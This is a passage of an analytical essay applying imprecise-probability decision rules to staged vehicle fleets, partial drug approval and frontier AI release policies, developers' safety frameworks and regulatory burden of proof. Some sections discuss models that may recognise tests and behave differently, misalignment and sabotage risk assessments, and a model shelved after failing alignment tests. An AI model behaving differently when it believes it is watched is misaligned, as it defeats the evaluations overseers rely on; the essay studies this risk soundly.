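A regulator who accepts a 5% risk at each stage could therefore let the fleet drive a further three times the distance it has already covered. If the fleet has been on the road for a year and stays the same size, the next stage can last three years. If it becomes ten times as large, the stage has to end after less than four months. Bishop and colleagues use calculations of this kind to set how fast a fleet may grow.

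Before the first mile, the probability of an accident could be as high as 10% even for a short trip, so the first stage needs some other protection, such as a driver who is ready to take over. Staged release limits how many cars are on the road when a fault appears, provided the developer stops after an accident, but it does not make the design safer. People near the first cars still face a risk they may not have agreed to. The calculation assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones, so a fleet that expands into new cities cannot rely on its full record.

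### Partial approval

In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, the economist Charles Manski applies minimax regret to a similar problem in medicine. He points out that in the United States, only the small fraction of patients in trials receive a new drug before approval, and permitted use then jumps on the day of approval. The trials are often too short to measure what matters, such as how long patients live, and rely on early signs instead. The range of possible effects can therefore stay wide even with larger trials of the same length.

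Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes giving the new drug to a fraction of patients and adjusting that fraction as evidence from long trials comes in. The release model shows how minimax regret sets the fraction. Suppose that benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users, that holding is worth 0, and that full release is worth between −9 and 0.9. If a fraction d of users receive the product, the regret is

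The value is 0.9 × (1 − d) in the best case for release and 9 × d in the worst case.

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at d = 1/11. The maximum regret is then about 0.82, compared with 0.9 for holding and 9 for full release. As evidence lowers the highest possible probability of harm, the fraction grows:

| Range of p | Value of full release | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | −9 to 0.9 | 9% |
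| 0.01% to 0.5% | −4 to 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.01% to 0.2% | −1 to 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0 to 0.9 | 100% |

Unlike the test that accepts or rejects a claim, this rule gives a decision throughout the middle zone, and small changes in the evidence produce small changes in use. It also includes the losses to people who go without a good product.

Manski defends splitting users between options as a way for society to spread a risk that an individual cannot spread. In an imaginary epidemic, one of two treatments saves everyone who receives it and the other saves nobody, but no one knows which is which. Under minimax regret, half the population would get each treatment, so half would survive. Someone who maximised expected survival under a single distribution would give everyone the treatment that seemed more likely to work, and everyone might die. But many people would object to a policy under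 which half the population is certain to die, and to treating identical patients differently.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies cases in which even unlimited data would only narrow a treatment's effect to a range. In a broad class of these problems, a planner who fixes a policy before seeing the data and considers only the worst case can do no better than to ignore the data. Minimax regret uses the data, but if the remaining range is wide enough, infinitely many policies satisfy it equally well, and a regulator would need another reason to choose one.

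Partial approval also depends on harm being proportional to use. That assumption is reasonable for most side effects of a drug, but it fails if a single copy of a product can cause the whole loss, for example because anyone who obtains it can pass it on. Releasing to 9% of users would then be worth 0.09 − 1,000p, compared with 1 − 1,000p for full release, so limiting users would give up most of the benefit without reducing the risk.

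## Releasing frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are among the most capable of their time. Their developers usually have too little relevant test data to estimate precisely the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so the range of defensible probabilities is wide. Developers release these models anyway, subject to their own policies and a few laws.

Almost none of these documents mention credal sets, and most state no probabilities, so describing them in those terms is an interpretation that might not match their intended meaning. But each document implies what to do in the case that the three-zone release model leaves open, where release is better under some probability distributions and worse under others.

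### What developers have to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its current version took effect in July 2026. It lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks in a report every three to six months, and its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate.

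A strong argument of this kind in effect shows that the upper probability of harm is low. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone, because the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. In the release model, holding back therefore has its own uncertain loss. If a pause might lower the overall risk by half a percentage point or raise it by a fifth of a point, the unanimity rule ranks neither pausing nor releasing above the other.

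Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes the same promise if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on the lower bound of the probability. If the chance that no competitor is close lies between 30% and 90%, the evidence is not clear and the first promise does not apply. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. When the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, the company therefore decides at its own discretion.

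Under its original, stricter policy, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the critic Nathan Calvin, who lists the loss of this commitment among the company's failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

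The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases, like those for aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

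The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Tests with alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case and releases the model only if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must include a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may fail. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

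A safety margin can work like an upper probability, but only if it is large enough to cover the range the evidence allows. Suppose a developer's risk limit is 0.1% and its best estimate is 0.04%. With a margin that doubles the estimate, the model passes at 0.08%. If the evidence allows anything up to 1%, the margin would have to multiply the estimate by 25, and the model would fail. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who has to justify it.

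| Framework | What must be shown | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | the model is far from a threshold | the company | stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | reasons for accepting the risk | the company | discretion, unless a promise to delay applies |
| OpenAI | safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | the company | the company may treat the threshold as crossed |
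| Google DeepMind | a safety case, once a critical level is reached | the company | early alerts prompt preparation |
| EU code | acceptable risk, with a margin | the developer, under EU supervision | do not proceed |

In every row, the organisation that wants to release the model is the first to judge whether the evidence is good enough. This may matter more than the wording of the test, because "strong", "sufficient" and "acceptable" are open to interpretation.

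### When a capability cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Under the policy in force at the time, the company needed an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from that capability threshold.

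This is an upper-probability rule. Let h be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, D the expected loss if it does and there are no extra safeguards, and c the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, the worst-case expected losses are

without safeguards: (highest h) × D
with safeguards: c

so Γ-maximin adds the safeguards whenever the highest h is above c/D. Suppose that c is 1, D is 50 and the evidence allows any h from 1% to 30%. The threshold is then 2%. Maximality gives no recommendation, because the safeguards are not worth their cost if h is 1%. Γ-maximin adds them, since the worst case is a loss of 15 without them and 1 with them.

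The rule is less strict when the precaution means a larger loss. If the only precaution had been to withhold the model, at a loss of 20 units, the threshold would have been 40% and Γ-maximin would have favored releasing it without safeguards. "We could not rule it out" was a persuasive reason in 2025 partly because Anthropic could add the safeguards and still sell the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this judgement was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold. The company used its best estimate to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the upper probability to decide whether to write the report.

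The current policy also mixes the two standards. The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, which calls for a best estimate. It must also be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, which requires much less evidence.

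Further tests can settle an unclear case, as they did for OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI first thought the model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. After more tests, the company's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that it had. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The finding required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

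### Restricting a release and shelving one

A developer that cannot justify a full release may be able to justify a limited one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

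An example shows why this can be easier to defend than either extreme. As before, suppose that full release brings a benefit of 1 and has a probability of between 0.01% and 1% of causing a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that restricted release brings a benefit of 0.3 and has a probability of between 0.001% and 0.02% of causing the same loss.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
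|---|---|---|
| Full release | −9 | 0.9 |
| Restricted release | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Restricted release is better than holding under every distribution, so maximality rules out holding. Maximality does not rank the two remaining options, but Γ-maximin and minimax regret both choose restricted release. Its advantage comes from choosing users who are unlikely to cause harm, not just from limiting their number. The argument also depends on the selected organisations keeping the model secure.

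Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Choosing users carefully offers less protection when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also had results that counted against the model, whereas Anthropic in 2025 had only been unable to rule out a danger. Someone who rejects Γ-maximin as too cautious could still agree with shelving a model that fails its developer's own tests.

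### Who has to prove what

The law needs a default for cases where neither side can prove its case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but sets no level of risk above which they may not release a model. When the case is unclear, the developer may therefore release the model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

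Two proposals from late 2026 have opposite defaults. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before they passed each limit, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

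Suppose that both systems used the same threshold, a 0.1% probability of catastrophe:

| Range of p | Government must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.05% | release | release |
| 0.01% to 1% | release | hold |
| 0.2% to 1% | block | hold |

The proposals differ only in the middle row, but most frontier models may fall in that row. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because a risk has to be far above 0.1% before a court would call it imminent.

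The default also affects who has a reason to look for evidence. A developer benefits from leaving the range of probabilities wide if the government has to prove danger, but has a reason to pay for tests that narrow it if the developer has to prove safety. Since the developer has the model, the training records and most of the relevant staff, this is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer. The counterargument is that a government could then stop any model by declaring every proof inadequate, because Bewley's inertia keeps the status quo unless an alternative is shown to be better.

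Both proposals are less clear than they appear in the table. Calvin called the standard in the leaked bill "enormously high" but accepted that the bill had good provisions. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. His later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it. Requiring developers to prove safety would make little difference if they decided for themselves what counts as adequate.

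### Why the ranges are wide

One reason is that these harms are rare or have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability every year. Three catastrophe-free years would rule out only annual probabilities above about 63%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out everything above 1% would take 299 such years. Any tighter limit has to come from arguments about how a catastrophe could happen and what would prevent it.

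Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this as a limitation of its assessment. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, that a safe model always passes the tests, and that a dangerous one passes with probability a. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9).

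This is about 0.6% if a is 5% and about 9.5% if a is 95%. Someone who doesn't know how well the model recognises tests has to allow for the whole range. Repeating similar tests would not help much, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others. The imperfect medical test raises a similar problem, but here the error rate is also unknown.

Anthropic's report divides the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with goals or behaviour their developers did not intend, into several factors and grades them in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the factors relate to one another. For severe misalignment that has gone unnoticed and affects most of a model's behaviour, the report grades the chance that it exists as "very low" and the chance that its harm escapes mitigation as "somewhat low". According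 to the post, the remaining factor, the harm if such misalignment exists, has no grade.

Words like these can cover a wide range of probabilities. A reader might take the first factor to be between 0.5% and 3%, and the second to be between 20% and 40%. If the chance that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe without mitigation is between 10% and 100%, the product of the three is between 0.01% and 1.2%. The top of that range is 120 times the bottom, and a limit of 0.1% would fall inside it. The post's author finds the structure helpful but many of the arguments "hand-wavy", because several of them infer safety from the absence of observed problems. That inference depends on the claim that models probably can't hide what they are doing.

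The overall grade also depends on judgement. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, though it accepted that the evidence could still support "very low".

Experts disagree too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. A senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). These figures are about AI in general, so they can't be compared directly with a limit for a single model. The developers' frameworks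 also don't set a limit on the probability of extinction.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research provides a test because it is at least partly numerical. In the policy's example, computing and better algorithms together improve AI ninefold in a normal year, so double the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold improvement. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before. The research organisation METR reviewed this conclusion with access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. The range of reasonable estimates of AI progress therefore included the threshold.

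This disagreement matters because Anthropic's promises to delay and its strictest requirement for outside review apply only to models that have crossed the threshold. If the company treats an unclear case as "not crossed", neither applies. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

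Outsiders usually have even less evidence. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers. The assessment notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A separate METR review of the misalignment risks, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. A member of the public should therefore have a wider credal set than METR, and METR a wider one than Anthropic.

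### Credal sets as a design tool for regulation

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) do use credal sets explicitly in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, but their set contains the distributions of test results that a regulator wants to prohibit, rather than those consistent with the evidence. They ask when a regulator, without seeing inside the models, can keep out every developer whose model breaks the rules and still attract every developer whose model complies.

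The mechanism works like a bet. A developer pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence states how much the developer may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap R. The menu has to meet two conditions:

- *Obedience.* A developer whose model breaks the rules cannot expect to earn more than C from any licence.
- *Feasibility.* A developer whose model complies can expect to earn more than C from at least one licence.

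Singh and colleagues consider developers who know how their models behave and care about expected profit. They prove that a menu can lead developers with prohibited models to stay out and the rest to enter if and only if the set of prohibited distributions is closed and convex.

Suppose a regulator limits two kinds of error to 5% of answers each. Model g makes the first kind in 8% of answers and never makes the second, and model h does the reverse. Both break the rules. A service that picks one of the two models at random for each question makes each kind of error in 4% of answers, so it complies. But its expected earnings from any licence are

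½ × (earnings with g) + ½ × (earnings with h),

which cannot be above C if neither part is. The regulator must therefore exclude the mixed service, although it complies, or offer a licence that would also be profitable for g or h. If the prohibited set is closed and convex, this problem cannot arise. For any distribution outside the set, there is then a way of scoring the test results that gives it a higher average than every distribution inside, and a licence can pay according to that score.

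This is awkward for regulators because the set of prohibited models is usually not convex when failing any one item on a checklist means failing overall. Regulators can either prohibit all mixtures of prohibited models too, which excludes some compliant developers, or replace the checklist with a single weighted score.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues defined three prohibited distributions over three outcomes, each with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 in a different order. A developer mixed them equally, giving each outcome a probability of one third. A regulator that tested the results separately against each of the three distributions granted a profitable licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not.

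Another experiment used image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. A classifier trained to also do well on the unusual pictures eventually earned its developer the full 250, while one trained in the ordinary way did not recover the fee.

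The mechanism places the burden of proof on the developer, as Altman and Brockman's proposal does, but it would be hard to use for catastrophic risks. The ratio C/R corresponds to the highest chance that a prohibited model passes an equivalent test, which here is 15/250, or 6%. To reduce that to 0.1%, the regulator would have to cap the developer's earnings at 1,000 times the fee. A model worth billions would then need a fee in the millions, paid before anyone knew the result. Developers may be able to afford that, but a more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the distribution of test results, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use.

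### Would explicit ranges improve decisions?

Developers could publish a range of probabilities for each serious harm and the rule they apply to it. Long (2025) argues in *Embracing Ambiguity* that evaluations obscure the worst outcomes when they reduce a model's behaviour to a single number. A range would also show whether critics disagree with a developer about the evidence or about how cautious to be. At present, METR and Anthropic can both call a risk "low" without anyone knowing whether they mean the same thing.

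Critics could reply that ranges would let people on both sides cite a respectable rule to justify the decision they already wanted. Someone who wants to delay a release only has to find an expert with a pessimistic estimate, since under Γ-maximin one such distribution can determine the decision. A developer who wants to release can cite maximality, which permits release in unclear cases.

Both problems come from choosing the rule after seeing the range. A developer could commit in advance to a threshold, a default and a standard for which estimates to include. It could also require more confidence for a full release than for a restricted one. People could still argue over which experts to include, but they would have to do so before they knew whom the answer would favour.

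An essay by Amodei suggests another objection. He rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair criticism of using a single range for "the risk from AI". But a decision needs a separate range for each option, such as release with safeguards, release to selected users or delay, and the criticism does not apply to those ranges.

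The harder problem is checking the risk estimates. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts whether their ranges are too narrow. But a developer that publishes an upper limit of 0.1% on a model's risk of catastrophe, when the true risk is 1%, will most likely see no catastrophe and may conclude that its estimate was right.
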